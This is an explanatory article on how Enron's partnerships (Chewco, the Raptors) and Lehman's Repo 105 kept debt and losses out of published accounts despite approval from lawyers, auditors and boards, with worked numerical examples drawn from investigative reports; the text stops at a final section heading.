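# How Enron and Lehman Brothers hid debt and losses through individually approved transactions

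## What Enron and Lehman hid, and whose approval they needed

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh largest company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed on September 15, 2008, with more than $600 billion in assets, in what is still the largest bankruptcy in US history. In the years before they failed, both published accounts that made them look safer than they were. Enron kept debt and investment losses out of its figures by dealing with partnerships run by members of its own finance staff. Lehman moved tens of billions of dollars of securities off its books for about a week around the end of each quarter, and did not report the money it had borrowed against them.

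The contracts behind these transactions existed, and the money did change hands. In most cases, someone whose job was to check had also agreed, whether an outside law firm, the auditor, the board of directors, or the company's own accountants. All of them were approvers, meaning that a transaction or a financial report needed their sign-off.

### How debt leaves a balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on one date. The difference is equity, the part that belongs to shareholders. For example, a company with $100 million of assets and $90 million of debt has $10 million of equity. Its leverage, which is assets divided by equity, is 10. If the company borrows another $20 million to buy bonds, its assets rise to $120 million and its debt to $110 million. Equity is still $10 million, so leverage rises to 12. A 5% fall in the value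 of the assets would have wiped out half the equity before the new loan, but would wipe out 60% after it. Lenders and credit rating agencies watch leverage for this reason.

Suppose the company wants to report leverage of 10 and keep the bonds. A few days before the quarter ends, it transfers the bonds to a bank for $20 million in cash, promises to buy them back the following week, and uses the cash to repay other loans. If its accountants record the transfer as a sale, the balance sheet shrinks, then grows again when the company borrows to buy the bonds back.

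| $ million | Before the loan | After the loan | Last day of the quarter | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| Debt | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 |
| Equity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leverage | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |

Investors see only the quarter-end column. The company still has to come up with $20 million within a week of that date, but its reported debt doesn't include that amount.

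A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a sale of securities with a promise to buy them back. Financial firms use repos every day as short-term loans, with the securities as collateral. The lender usually wants securities worth a little more than the cash it lends, and the difference is called the haircut. A loan of $100 against $102 of bonds has a haircut of $2. Valukas (2010), the lawyer who examined Lehman's failure for the bankruptcy court, described repos in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* as a legitimate way to raise short-term money. Accountants normally treat repos as loans, so the borrower keeps the bonds on its balance sheet and records the debt there too. Repo 105 was Lehman's name for repos with a haircut of at least 5%, which it booked as sales.

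The invented company could also keep the $20 million off its books by setting up a partnership, called a special-purpose entity (SPE), to borrow the money and hold the bonds. Ordinarily a company must consolidate the entities it controls, which means adding their assets, debts and results to its own, and that would bring the figures back to 120 and 110. Enron wanted to avoid consolidating its SPEs. William Powers, a law school dean who led an inquiry for Enron's board, described the test of the time in findings that appear in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-773*. An owner independent of the company had to control the SPE, contribute equity worth at least 3% of its assets, and keep that equity at risk throughout. For a $20 million partnership, the outside stake would be $600,000. A company that met the test could lawfully leave the partnership's debt out of its accounts, and Powers told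 the senators that Enron could have done so in some of its deals had it followed the rules.

Both companies had pressing reasons to report less debt. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, a 2002 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes how Enron's trading business needed large credit lines to settle contracts at the end of each business day. Enron's access to cheap credit depended on its rating, so the company set about lowering its reported debt and smoothing its earnings to suit the rating agencies. At the end of June 2008, Lehman's new chief financial officer, Ian Lowitt, estimated that a one-notch downgrade would require $1.7 billion of extra collateral and a two-notch downgrade $3.4 billion.

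### The approvers and their ordinary jobs

Outside lawyers draft the contracts and, where a deal depends on a point of law, write a legal opinion, which is a letter explaining how the law applies to a given set of facts and assumptions. In a true sale opinion, for instance, they state that a transfer is legally a sale and not a loan. They do not normally verify the client's facts, and accounting is outside their field. Enron's main outside law firm was Vinson & Elkins. For Repo 105, Lehman relied on an opinion from Linklaters in London.

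The outside auditor examines the annual accounts and issues an audit opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under accepted accounting principles. It gives the quarterly figures a lighter review. An item is material if it is large or important enough to affect the judgement of someone reading the accounts. No single number defines this, but auditors set working thresholds. In a working paper on reopening a closed balance sheet, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, treated an item as material if it moved net leverage (Lehman's own ratio of net assets to tangible equity) by 0.1, alone or together with other items, which was typically about $1.8 billion. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also advised Enron on how to structure the partnership deals, so it was auditing arrangements it had helped to design. It charged Enron $5.7 million for that advice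 on top of the audit fee.

A company's board of directors oversees its managers on behalf of the shareholders. Directors must keep within the company's powers, put its interests before their own, and take reasonable care, but courts otherwise leave them wide discretion over business decisions. Boards do much of their work in committees. By 2001 Enron's Finance Committee had to approve major transactions of $75 million or more, while its Audit and Compliance Committee approved the financial statements and dealt with Andersen. An audit committee ordinarily does more than check compliance with rules. In 2000 a commission on audit committees recommended that they discuss with the auditor the "quality, not just the acceptability" of a company's accounting. Enron's directors had little time for this. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the full board normally met five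 times a year, and committee meetings lasted an hour or two.

Accountants and risk officers inside the company see a deal first. Enron's board required chief accounting officer Richard Causey and chief risk officer Richard Buy to review and approve every transaction with chief financial officer Andrew Fastow's partnerships. Lehman's global financial controller oversaw the preparation of its public filings.

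US public companies file an annual report, the Form 10-K, and a Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters. Both forms contain financial figures and a prose section, management's discussion and analysis, in which managers explain the company's condition and must mention known events that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on it. Disclosure counsel are the lawyers who advise on what these filings must tell investors. Vinson & Elkins did some of this work for Enron. Valukas found that Lehman's outside disclosure counsel did not know that Repo 105 existed.

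### Enron to December 2001

Enron had grown from a pipeline and power plant business into a trader of energy contracts that also held large investments in other companies. In November 1997 it used a partnership named Chewco to keep a joint venture and its debt off the balance sheet. In 1999 the board let Fastow run and invest in two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. By June 2001 Enron had made more than 20 deals with them, including hedges against investment losses through entities named the Raptors. The chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned that August. On October 16 Enron announced an after-tax charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both from dealings with LJM2. In November it restated its accounts back to 1997. That same month, a merger with Dynegy, another energy company, fell through, and the rating agencies downgraded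 Enron below investment grade. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

Enron had concealed both debt and losses. The restatement added between $561 million and $711 million of debt for each year from 1997 to 2000 and reduced profits for those four years by a total of $508 million. The hidden investment losses were larger. Enron had booked gains while its holdings rose in value. When they fell, it reported that outside parties would cover the losses, but those parties' main asset was Enron's own stock. Powers's committee wrote that this overstated earnings by almost $1 billion from the third quarter of 2000 through the third quarter of 2001. In his testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), Powers put the figure at more than $1 billion, over 70% of the earnings Enron had reported for those 15 months.

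These figures cover only a small part of the company. Powers told the U.S. Senate that he had seen estimates of close to 3,000 Enron partnerships, of which his committee examined three. The committee could not compel testimony, Fastow told it very little, and one of its three members had sat on Enron's board during the events. In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman called the committee's conclusions "extremely self-serving" and stood by the testimony of Andersen's chief executive that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. That dispute is mostly about blame, while the restated debt and profits are Enron's own corrections to its accounts.

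### Lehman to September 2008

Lehman started the Repo 105 programme in about 2001. It could not find an American law firm to write the opinion it wanted, so it used the Linklaters letter. That letter was on English law, so Lehman's American units passed their securities to the London arm to carry out the deals. In mid-2007, as the mortgage crisis began, investors and analysts started pressing investment banks to reduce leverage. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, ordered a firm-wide reduction by January 2008, mainly in real estate and leveraged loans, but many of those assets were hard to sell without a large loss. Meanwhile, Lehman's quarter-end use of Repo 105 rose from $38.6 billion in November 2007 to $49.1 billion in February 2008 and $50.38 billion in May. Lehman reported a quarterly loss of $2.8 billion in June and announced another of $3.9 billion on September 10. It filed for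 bankruptcy five days later.

Lehman hid borrowing, which made its leverage look lower than it was. It reported net leverage of 12.1 for the end of May 2008, but without Repo 105 the ratio would have been 13.9. Most of the securities involved were government bonds and similar assets that were easy to sell, so Repo 105 did not hide losses on them the way the Raptors hid losses on Enron's investments. It did let Lehman put off selling other assets. An internal paper of February 2007 argued for more Repo 105 because selling mortgage assets before the end of the quarter would bring large losses and hurt the firm's reputation. Lehman stated in the notes to its accounts that it treated repos as financings, and Martin Kelly, a former global financial controller, told Valukas that even a careful reader of the filings would not have discovered the practice. The rating agencies, the regulators and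 Lehman's directors told Valukas they had not known about it and would have wanted to.

### Why approval did not make the reports lawful

Prosecutors won convictions of Enron executives, including Fastow and Skilling. At Lehman, Valukas found colorable claims against Fuld and three former chief financial officers for breach of their duties to the company, and against Ernst & Young for professional negligence. A colorable claim is a civil claim with enough evidence to be worth bringing, not a finding of liability. Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, the US accounting standard on when a transfer of financial assets counts as a sale, but he thought the claims over misleading reports could stand either way.

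In an older criminal case, *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court held that technical compliance with accounting principles may be evidence of good faith but is not necessarily conclusive, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The critical test was "whether the financial statements as a whole fairly present the financial position" of the company, which a lawyer reviewing a single contract does not have to decide.

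An approver can also misapply the rules. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the firm had been wrong in 1999 when it concluded that an LJM1 entity passed the test for staying off Enron's books. Even a correct approval can cover too little. If Repo 105 transfers were sales under SFAS 140, Lehman had no debt to record for them. But it had promised to buy back tens of billions of dollars of securities within days, and Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence for a court to find that management's discussion should have disclosed the promise.

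## Deciding whether an entity may stay off the balance sheet: Chewco

Enron could leave Chewco and JEDI, the joint venture Chewco invested in, out of its accounts only if Chewco had enough outside equity to count as independent. Enron's accountants treated Chewco as independent, and Arthur Andersen agreed.

### What a reviewer had to check

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) explains that the rules presumed a sponsor should consolidate its SPE, so the company had to show that the SPE met the 3% test. The outside investment had to be substantial. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, treated 3% of the SPE's total capital as the minimum and said the right level for a particular SPE depended on its circumstances. If payouts later took the outside owner's stake below the minimum, the owner had to put more in. Money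 the owner was sure to get back, through a guaranty, a letter of credit or a promised return, did not count as at risk.

Control was harder to judge because it depended on the rights each investor had against the others. Neither a majority stake nor day-to-day management settled the question. A general partner, who runs the partnership, was presumed to control it unless the partnership agreement left the major decisions to others.

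An SPE with $100 million of capital might borrow $97 million from a bank and raise $3 million from an outside investor. If that investor also controls the SPE, the sponsor may keep it off its balance sheet. But if the sponsor privately promises to refund $1 million of the investor's money, only $2 million is still at risk. That is too little, so the sponsor must put the whole $97 million loan on its own balance sheet.

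Much of this guidance grew out of leasing. A company that wanted a new building without taking on the debt would have an SPE borrow the money, buy the building and lease it to the company. Sponsors then used SPEs for other purposes, and SEC staff worried that accountants had no common practice for them. In response, a task force of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting standards, issued several statements. Davis, in *When to consolidate a special purpose entity*, lists three items of SPE guidance and notes that the board had given examples of a "controlling financial interest" but had never defined the term.

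The 3% minimum was meant to make the rules stricter. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, testified in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Enron Collapse* (2001) that before the minimum existed, sponsors had been quite willing to lend an SPE all of its capital. But sponsors had little reason to go above the minimum, because outside investors expect a share of the profits and raising their stake from 3% to 4% brought no further benefit to the sponsor's balance sheet.

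Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told the same hearing that accountants had argued for years over whether to look at who controlled an SPE or at who bore its risks and rewards. He said the supporters of control had won, so Enron could keep 97% of the risks and rewards of an entity that was off its balance sheet. He added that Andersen had been on the losing side, a claim that served the firm's interests ten days after Enron's bankruptcy. The rule that later replaced the 3% test did give more weight to risks and rewards. According to GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities*, it depends on whether any one party has most of the expected gains or losses. Some people still wanted a numerical threshold, though. A list of questions about the draft rule, on the accounting website IAS Plus, includes whether 10% equity would be a "safe harbor".

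### Why Enron needed a new partner

Enron set up Joint Energy Development Investment, or JEDI, in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Each put in $250 million, Enron in its own stock and CalPERS in cash. Because the two partners controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not consolidate it. Enron recorded its share of JEDI's gains and losses but left JEDI's debt off its own balance sheet.

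In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS, its partner in JEDI, to join a second, $1 billion partnership, but believed the fund would not invest in both at once. The two agreed that CalPERS would give up its stake in JEDI for $383 million. Enron would then have to consolidate JEDI unless another independent partner replaced CalPERS.

Fastow first proposed that he manage the new partner, Chewco, with most of its equity coming from outside investors. Enron's own lawyers and Vinson & Elkins advised that his participation would have to be disclosed in the proxy statement sent to shareholders, and that Enron's code of conduct required the approval of Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive. Enron replaced Fastow with his subordinate Michael Kopper, who was too junior for the disclosure requirement to apply but still needed Lay's approval under the code. Lay said that nobody had asked him for it. Skilling,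 then Enron's president, said that he had approved Kopper's role himself, which the code did not allow him to do.

Vinson & Elkins prepared Chewco's legal papers in about 48 hours in early November. Chewco and its owners then borrowed the entire $383 million from two banks, and Enron guaranteed the loans. At that point Chewco failed the test, because an Enron employee controlled it and it had no equity. The Enron staff working on the deal knew this but meant to put a proper structure in place by the end of the year. Ben Glisan, who was mainly responsible for the accounting, believed this would be soon enough to keep JEDI unconsolidated.

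The board's Executive Committee considered the deal by telephone on November 5. Fastow described Chewco as an SPE unaffiliated with Enron and presented a diagram of the planned financing that included $11 million of "equity". According to Powers and colleagues, neither the diagram nor the minutes indicated who would provide it. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes do not mention his personal stake. The directors voted to guarantee Chewco's loans, which exposed Enron to Chewco's debts but did not settle whether Chewco passed the 3% test.

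### The $11.5 million of equity

Enron and Kopper prepared an offering document and contacted possible investors, but found none. By the end of December they had put together this financing instead:

| Source of Chewco's capital | $ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays Bank loan, guaranteed by Enron | 240.0 | 62.6% |
| Advance from JEDI | 132.0 | 34.4% |
| Equity | 11.5 | 3.0% |
| Total | 383.5 | 100% |

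Three percent of $383.5 million is $11.5 million, so the structure had no equity above the minimum. Kopper supplied about $125,000 of it. Barclays advanced the other $11.4 million to two shell companies, Big River and Little River. Big River then invested the money in Chewco as the limited partner, an investor who does not manage the business.

Barclays wanted to treat these advances as loans, while Enron and Chewco needed to treat them as equity, so the documents were written to suit both. They resembled promissory notes and loan agreements, but were titled "certificates" and "funding agreements" and required the shell companies to pay "yield" instead of interest. Powers and colleagues write that this was not unusual in SPE financing at the time.

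Enron and Kopper also tried to meet the control condition. They limited Kopper's powers as manager of Chewco's general partner, and Kopper transferred his interest in the two shell companies to William Dodson. By 2002 Enron's finance staff commonly knew that Dodson was Kopper's domestic partner, but the Powers committee could not establish what the staff had known in 1997. The committee thought the limits and the transfer might have been enough. Even if Kopper did control Chewco, it was unclear whether his control counted as Enron's, because he was not a senior officer.

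### The reserve accounts

Barclays wanted security for its $11.4 million. The first plan was meant to preserve the appearance of equity. The shell companies would build up cash reserves from a small share of JEDI's future payouts, and Barclays could not use that cash if doing so would take Chewco's equity below 3%. But Barclays ultimately insisted that the reserve accounts hold $6.6 million on the day the deal closed, all of it pledged to repaying its advances.

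The cash came from JEDI, which had sold one of its investments, Coda Energy, in November. Chewco's share of the proceeds was $16.6 million. In a letter dated December 30, 1997, Enron and Chewco agreed that Chewco could use part of its share to fund reserve accounts of $6,382,600 for Big River and $197,400 for Little River, a total of $6,580,000. Vinson & Elkins prepared the letter, and an Enron officer and Kopper signed it. JEDI wired the cash to Barclays at closing.

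According to the letter, Barclays could recover $6.6 million of its money whatever happened to Chewco's investment. That part was therefore not at risk, which disqualified Chewco from staying off the balance sheet.

| What the reviewer counts as outside equity | $ million | Share of Chewco's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays' advances and Kopper's money | 11.5 | 3.0% |
| The same, less the pledged cash | 4.9 | 1.3% |
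| Barclays' advances less the pledged cash, without Kopper's money | 4.8 | 1.3% |
| Nothing, if Barclays' advances are loans and Kopper is an insider | 0 | 0% |

Chewco needed $11.5 million of outside equity to meet the 3% requirement. It had at most $4.9 million, enough for an SPE with about $164 million of capital. A strict reviewer could have rejected Chewco without seeing the letter, because Kopper worked for Enron and without his $125,000 the outside equity was 2.97%.

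### Who knew about the pledged cash

Kopper signed the letter and all the agreements with Barclays, so there is little doubt that he knew. Glisan went to meetings where people discussed the details of the reserve accounts and the collateral. When Enron showed him the evidence in October 2001, he apparently agreed that no one could reasonably argue Chewco had met the 3% standard, but said he had not known at the time what the evidence showed. Powers and colleagues wrote that if he did know, he could not plausibly have thought Chewco met the standard. Many others who worked on the deal for Enron, including the officer who had signed the letter and authorised the wire transfer, said they remembered nothing about the reserves. Other witnesses recalled open discussion of the reserves, and a good deal of paperwork from 1997 supports their account.

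Andersen billed Enron $80,000 for its review of Chewco in 1997. Berardino testified that the firm had known $11.4 million came from "a large international financial institution" and had concluded that it satisfied the 3% requirement. He said nobody had told the firm about the cash in the reserve accounts. He told the House Committee on Financial Services that one part of Enron had met the equity requirement while a completely separate part offered the same investor a compensating balance, meaning cash held for the lender's protection. "When you look at the two together it flunks the test," he said. He said he did not know whether anyone had kept the two arrangements separate on purpose.

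If that is right, Andersen checked the equity correctly using the papers it had, but did not connect them with a second set. The evidence is mixed. Enron may well have kept things from its auditor. The contract for its 2001 buyout of Chewco described $5.7 million of payments as "breakage costs", and Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron chose this vague label because Andersen was less likely to notice it. But the idea of two separate parts of Enron fits poorly with Glisan's presence at the meetings, since he was in charge of the accounting. Andersen's working papers also show that it knew of the $16.6 million payment to Chewco and traced cash disbursements to JEDI's records. The committee saw only some of those papers and could not interview Andersen's staff, so it could not determine whether the firm knew about the reserves.

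Even by its own account, Andersen knew that almost all of the supposedly risky equity came from one financial institution. Banks usually ask for security, and if Andersen had asked Barclays directly what security it had for its $11.4 million, the firm would probably have learned about the reserve accounts.

It is also unclear why Enron left the structure defective, since another $6.6 million of genuine outside equity would have covered the shortfall and Enron had every incentive to find it. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was carelessness, bad judgement or the self-interest of Kopper and others. Kopper did have a reason to avoid a real outside investor, who would have wanted a share of the roughly $10.5 million that he and Dodson received on their $125,000 investment.

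### How $6.6 million became $711 million

In late October 2001, after press reports about Chewco, Enron's board asked for a briefing. Enron's accountants and lawyers went back through the files, found the documents on the reserve accounts and took them to Andersen. Both companies concluded that Enron should have consolidated Chewco from the start. Enron announced the restatement on November 8. Chewco and JEDI changed its accounts as follows:

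| $ million | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

The reductions total $405 million, about four-fifths of the $508 million that Enron cut from its profits for those years. The rest came from an entity connected with LJM1. The debt column shows what Enron owed at different dates, so its figures cannot be added together. All the debt in the restatement came from Chewco and JEDI.

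The amounts are so much larger than the shortfall because the rule was all or nothing. Enron could not consolidate just 57% of Chewco to match the 57% of required equity that was missing. Once Chewco failed the test, Enron had to consolidate all of it. JEDI then failed too, because its only partner besides Enron was no longer independent, so Enron had to add JEDI's debts to its balance sheet as well. Most of the added debt was presumably JEDI's, because Barclays' $240 million loan to Chewco accounts for only about a third of the $711 million for 1997, and Chewco repaid that loan in December 1998.

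Enron's profits seem to have fallen partly because a company cannot earn income from itself. Enron had charged Chewco a $10 million fee for guaranteeing the Barclays loan and booked it all in December 1997. In March 1998 it booked another $25.7 million from management fees that JEDI was due to pay through 2003. JEDI also held 12 million Enron shares, and Enron had been recording part of their rise in value as income, although accounting rules generally bar a company from counting gains on its own stock as income.

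An accurate check in 1997 would have shown that Chewco did not qualify to stay off Enron's balance sheet, but the likely remedy was to raise another $6.6 million from outside investors. If Chewco had also met the control requirement, Enron could then have lawfully kept the debt off its balance sheet. Enron would still have been guaranteeing Chewco's $240 million loan, and readers of its balance sheet would not have seen what Chewco and JEDI owed.

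## Checking whether a hedge is real: the Raptors

Chewco kept debt out of Enron's accounts, and the partnerships that Fastow ran from 1999 kept out losses. Enron held large stakes in other companies, which it called merchant investments. It marked these stakes to market, which meant recording any rise in their value each quarter as income and any fall as a loss. It used contracts that it called hedges to offset those losses.

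### What a hedge has to do

A hedge makes someone else bear a loss. Suppose a company owns shares worth $100 million and worries that they will fall. It pays a bank for a put option, the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, here $100 million. If the shares drop to $60 million, the company loses $40 million on them and gains $40 million on the option. The bank loses $40 million, less its fee.

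A reviewer should therefore ask who will pay if the investment loses value, and whether that party has enough money of its own. If the company supplied the money, it is still $40 million poorer, even though its income statement shows no loss.

Meeting the 3% rule does not show that a hedge is real. If an SPE with $100 million of assets and the minimum $3 million of outside equity had to pay out $40 million, at most $3 million would come from the outside investor.

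### The Rhythms hedge

In March 1998 Enron paid $10 million for 5.4 million shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet service provider. Rhythms went public in April 1999 at $21 a share and closed the first day at $69. By May Enron's stake was worth about $300 million, but Enron had agreed not to sell before the end of the year. According to Powers and colleagues, buying a commercial hedge for a holding this large and hard to sell would have been virtually impossible or prohibitively expensive.

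Enron also had contracts to buy its own shares at a fixed price, and these had gained value as its share price rose. Enron could not normally record that gain as income, so Fastow and Glisan proposed using it to back a hedge. Fastow formed LJM1 in June 1999, after the board approved his role, with $1 million of his own money and $15 million from two investors apparently linked to the banks CSFB and NatWest.

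Enron transferred 3.4 million of its shares to LJM1. Their market value was $276 million, but LJM1 could not sell most of them for four years, so the parties valued them at about $168 million. In return, LJM1 gave Enron a note promising to pay $64 million. LJM1 then put 1.6 million of the shares and $3.75 million in cash into a new entity, Swap Sub. Swap Sub gave Enron the right to sell it the Rhythms stake at $56 a share.

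The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers wrote an opinion that the exchange was fair. It valued the shares Enron gave up at $170 million to $223 million, and the option and note Enron received at $164 million to $204 million. Even if the exchange was fair, Swap Sub could not have paid Enron in full had Rhythms become worthless. It would have owed about $302 million but had about $84 million in assets, nearly all of them Enron shares.

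Vincent Kaminski, the head of Enron's research group, said he had advised against the deal, partly for this reason. Buy, his supervisor, did not recall the conversation. In early 2000 Kaminski's analysts calculated a 68% probability that Swap Sub would default.

Swap Sub also failed the 3% test. The option was a liability of about $104 million, so on its first day Swap Sub owed about $20 million more than it had. Andersen's working papers contain calculations that ignored the restriction on selling the shares. At full market price, the shares in Swap Sub were worth about $130 million, which turns the deficit into a surplus of about $30 million. In November 2001, Enron announced that it should have consolidated Swap Sub from 1999 (Enron, 2001). The correction reduced its profit by $95 million for 1999 and $8 million for 2000.

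Enron ended the hedge in the spring of 2000, after Rhythms stock had fallen and the options were worth $207 million to Enron. It exchanged the options and about $27 million in cash for 3.1 million of its own shares. Its accountants valued the shares at $234 million and treated the exchange as equal, but with a discount for the restriction on selling, the shares were worth about $161 million. Fastow's family foundation had put $25,000 into a partnership connected with the deal that March, and documents show that it received $4.5 million on May 1. Glisan, who was designing the first Raptor for Enron at the time, said he had received about $1 million on an investment of $5,800.

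### Raptor I, step by step

LJM2, which Fastow formed in October 1999, was much larger. About 50 investors, including banks, insurers and a teachers' pension fund, committed most of its $394 million. Between April and September 2000 Enron and LJM2 created four SPEs, the Raptors, to hedge Enron's merchant investments. Raptor I used a company named Talon.

Enron gave Talon a $50 million note, plus Enron shares and share contracts with a market value of $537 million. Talon could not sell, pledge or hedge the shares for three years, so Enron priced them about 35% lower, at $350 million. In return, Talon gave Enron a $400 million note. LJM2 invested $30 million in cash, the outside equity that kept Talon off Enron's books.

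Enron then calculated how large a loss Talon could cover, counting the shares at their full price. It reasoned that Talon could sell them at that price to meet its obligations.

| Talon at the start | $ million |
|---|---|
| Enron shares and share contracts at market price | 537 |
| Note from Enron | 50 |
| Cash from LJM2 | 30 |
| Less: Talon's note to Enron | −400 |
| Losses Talon could cover | 217 |

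Of the $217 million, $187 million was the discount that Enron had given Talon on the shares. The other $30 million came from LJM2, which soon got it back. There was an understanding that Talon would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received $41 million or a 30% annual return, whichever was greater. This understanding appeared neither in Talon's documents nor in the presentation to the board.

To produce the money, Enron paid Talon $41 million for a put option on 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50, when the shares stood at $68. Enron was betting that its own share price would fall sharply. The bet was poor because Talon would have run out of other assets to pay with once the price reached about $47. In August 2000 Causey and Fastow settled the option early. Talon returned $4 million to Enron and paid LJM2 $41 million.

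The accounts treated the $41 million as a return on LJM2's investment, so the original $30 million still counted as equity at risk. But Fastow told LJM2's investors that they had already received their "return of and on capital". Andersen knew about these payments. *Preliminary Investigation of Allegations of an Anonymous Employee* (Hendricks, 2001), a letter from Vinson & Elkins to Enron, reported that Andersen was comfortable that the payments did not undermine LJM2's equity under the SPE rules.

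Talon could now begin hedging Enron's investments through total return swaps, contracts under which Talon would receive any future gain on an investment and pay Enron for any future loss. The derivatives covered investments of about $734 million. When an investment fell in value, Enron recorded the loss and an equal gain from the swap. It could record that gain only while Talon's assets covered its debts. Otherwise, Enron had to record a credit reserve, a charge for money it did not expect to collect.

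The contracts were all dated August 3, although the two sides did not agree on many of them until mid-September. Shares of Avici Systems, one of Enron's largest holdings, reached a record $162.50 on August 3 and fell to $95 by the end of September. The early date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses on Avici, most of which had occurred before the two sides reached an agreement. An independent party would have refused that date, but LJM2 had little reason to object because it had already recovered its money.

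On September 1 Stuart Zisman, a lawyer in Enron's North American business, wrote in a memo that most of the investments going into the Raptor were "bad ones" and that people might think Enron was cooking its books. He later told senior lawyers that he did not know whether Enron had picked only bad assets. They and the executives who received the memo believed the claim was untrue and did nothing further.

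### When both prices fall

A hypothetical vehicle built like Talon holds 10 million of its sponsor's shares and $30 million in cash. It owes the sponsor $400 million on a note and has promised to cover any loss on a group of investments. With a share price of *P* dollars and a loss of *L* million dollars, it can pay everything it owes only if 10*P* + 30 is at least 400 + *L*. The largest loss it can cover, in millions of dollars, is therefore 10*P* − 370.

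| Share price | Loss on the investments ($ million) | Vehicle's assets ($ million) | Vehicle's debts ($ million) | Surplus or shortfall ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0 | 630 | 400 | +230 |
| $60 | 200 | 630 | 600 | +30 |
| $50 | 200 | 530 | 600 | −70 |
| $40 | 300 | 430 | 700 | −270 |
| $70 | 300 | 730 | 700 | +30 |

Each $1 fall in the sponsor's share price reduces the vehicle's cover by $10 million. The vehicle can cover a $200 million loss when the shares are at $60 but not when they are at $50, and at $37 it cannot cover any loss. The hedge is therefore weakest when the sponsor's share price is low, which is when the sponsor can least afford another loss.

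The hedges in the rows with a surplus also fail the test, because the vehicle pays the sponsor with shares the sponsor provided. Powers told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that even if the hedges had held, Enron would just have been paying itself back. On the income statement, though, these hedges look the same as a hedge with a bank. As long as Enron's share price kept rising, the Raptors could cover ever larger losses, and hiding those losses helped keep the price up.

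Enron disclosed this feature to its directors. The presentation to the Finance Committee on May 1, 2000 stated that Talon's capital would be Enron stock and its capacity would grow with Enron's share price, and listed a substantial fall in that price as a risk. The corporate secretary's notes on the presentation read, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that a board with this much financial expertise had all it needed to see that the hedge was not real. The directors replied that management had concealed key problems. The presentation did leave some things out. For example, it mentioned LJM2's 30% return but not the $41 million minimum.

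Raptors II and IV followed the same pattern, except that Enron funded them with rights to receive Enron shares in 2003 if the price was high enough by then. Raptor III was even weaker. Enron wanted to hedge its interest in The New Power Company, an electricity retailer it had created, but had no Enron shares readily available, so it gave the vehicle about 24 million New Power shares instead. The vehicle was therefore insuring Enron against a fall in the same stock it would have to pay with. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that any director except Skilling knew of Raptor III.

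Enron transferred the New Power shares at $10.75 each on September 27, 2000, although five days earlier it had told some employees to expect an offering price of $18 to $20. New Power went public on October 5 at $21 and closed at $27. LJM2 was allotted $39.5 million that day on an investment it had made about a week before. Raptor III then agreed to cover Enron for any fall below $21 on 18 million shares, which let Enron lock in a gain of about $370 million.

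At a New Power share price of *P* dollars, Raptor III held shares worth 24*P* million dollars and owed Enron 18 × (21 − *P*) million dollars on the swap. Ignoring its cash, it could pay the swap in full unless the price fell below $9. But it also owed Enron $259 million on a note for the shares, and Enron left this debt out when it calculated the vehicle's capacity to pay. With the note included, Raptor III could not have paid everything it owed at a price below about $15. New Power was trading under $10 by mid-November.

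### Enron supports its own insurer

Enron's accountants tracked the Raptors' capacity every day. On October 30, 2000, Enron put a "collar" on the shares Talon held. Enron would make up the difference if the price fell below $81, and Talon would hand over any gain above $116. Enron was now promising to pay Talon so that Talon could pay Enron. The collar also contradicted the 35% discount, which depended on Talon being unable to hedge the shares. Causey signed the waiver. Enron later added similar collars to Raptors II and IV.

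By late December 2000 Enron had recorded slightly more than $500 million of gains on its contracts with the Raptors, but Raptors I and III could no longer cover what they owed. Enron had all four vehicles guarantee one another for 45 days spanning the year-end. Raptor IV had not hedged anything, so its whole capacity was available to support the others. With Andersen's agreement, Enron recorded no credit reserve for the year. The guarantees made little difference to the underlying risk, because three of the four vehicles depended on Enron's share price.

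That price kept falling, and by the end of March 2001 the shortfall had reached $504 million. Enron replaced the temporary guarantee with a permanent one and promised up to 18 million more shares in case the earlier share contracts produced nothing. It also sold Raptors II and IV another 12 million shares in exchange for notes, at $47 a share when the market price was $61. The discount added about $170 million of capacity. Enron justified the discount by barring the vehicles from hedging the shares for four years, but at the same time it gave them collars that hedged the shares. Kaminski's group had calculated the discount without knowing about the collars. When he found out months later, he told Andersen that the discount and the collars could not be reconciled.

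With these changes, Enron recorded a credit loss of $36.6 million for the quarter instead of $504 million. Powers and colleagues found no sign that the board knew about the shortfall or the restructuring. Several senior employees said that Skilling, by then chief executive, had made fixing the shortfall one of the company's top priorities. Skilling said he had known of the problem only in general terms.

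### The charge and the missing equity

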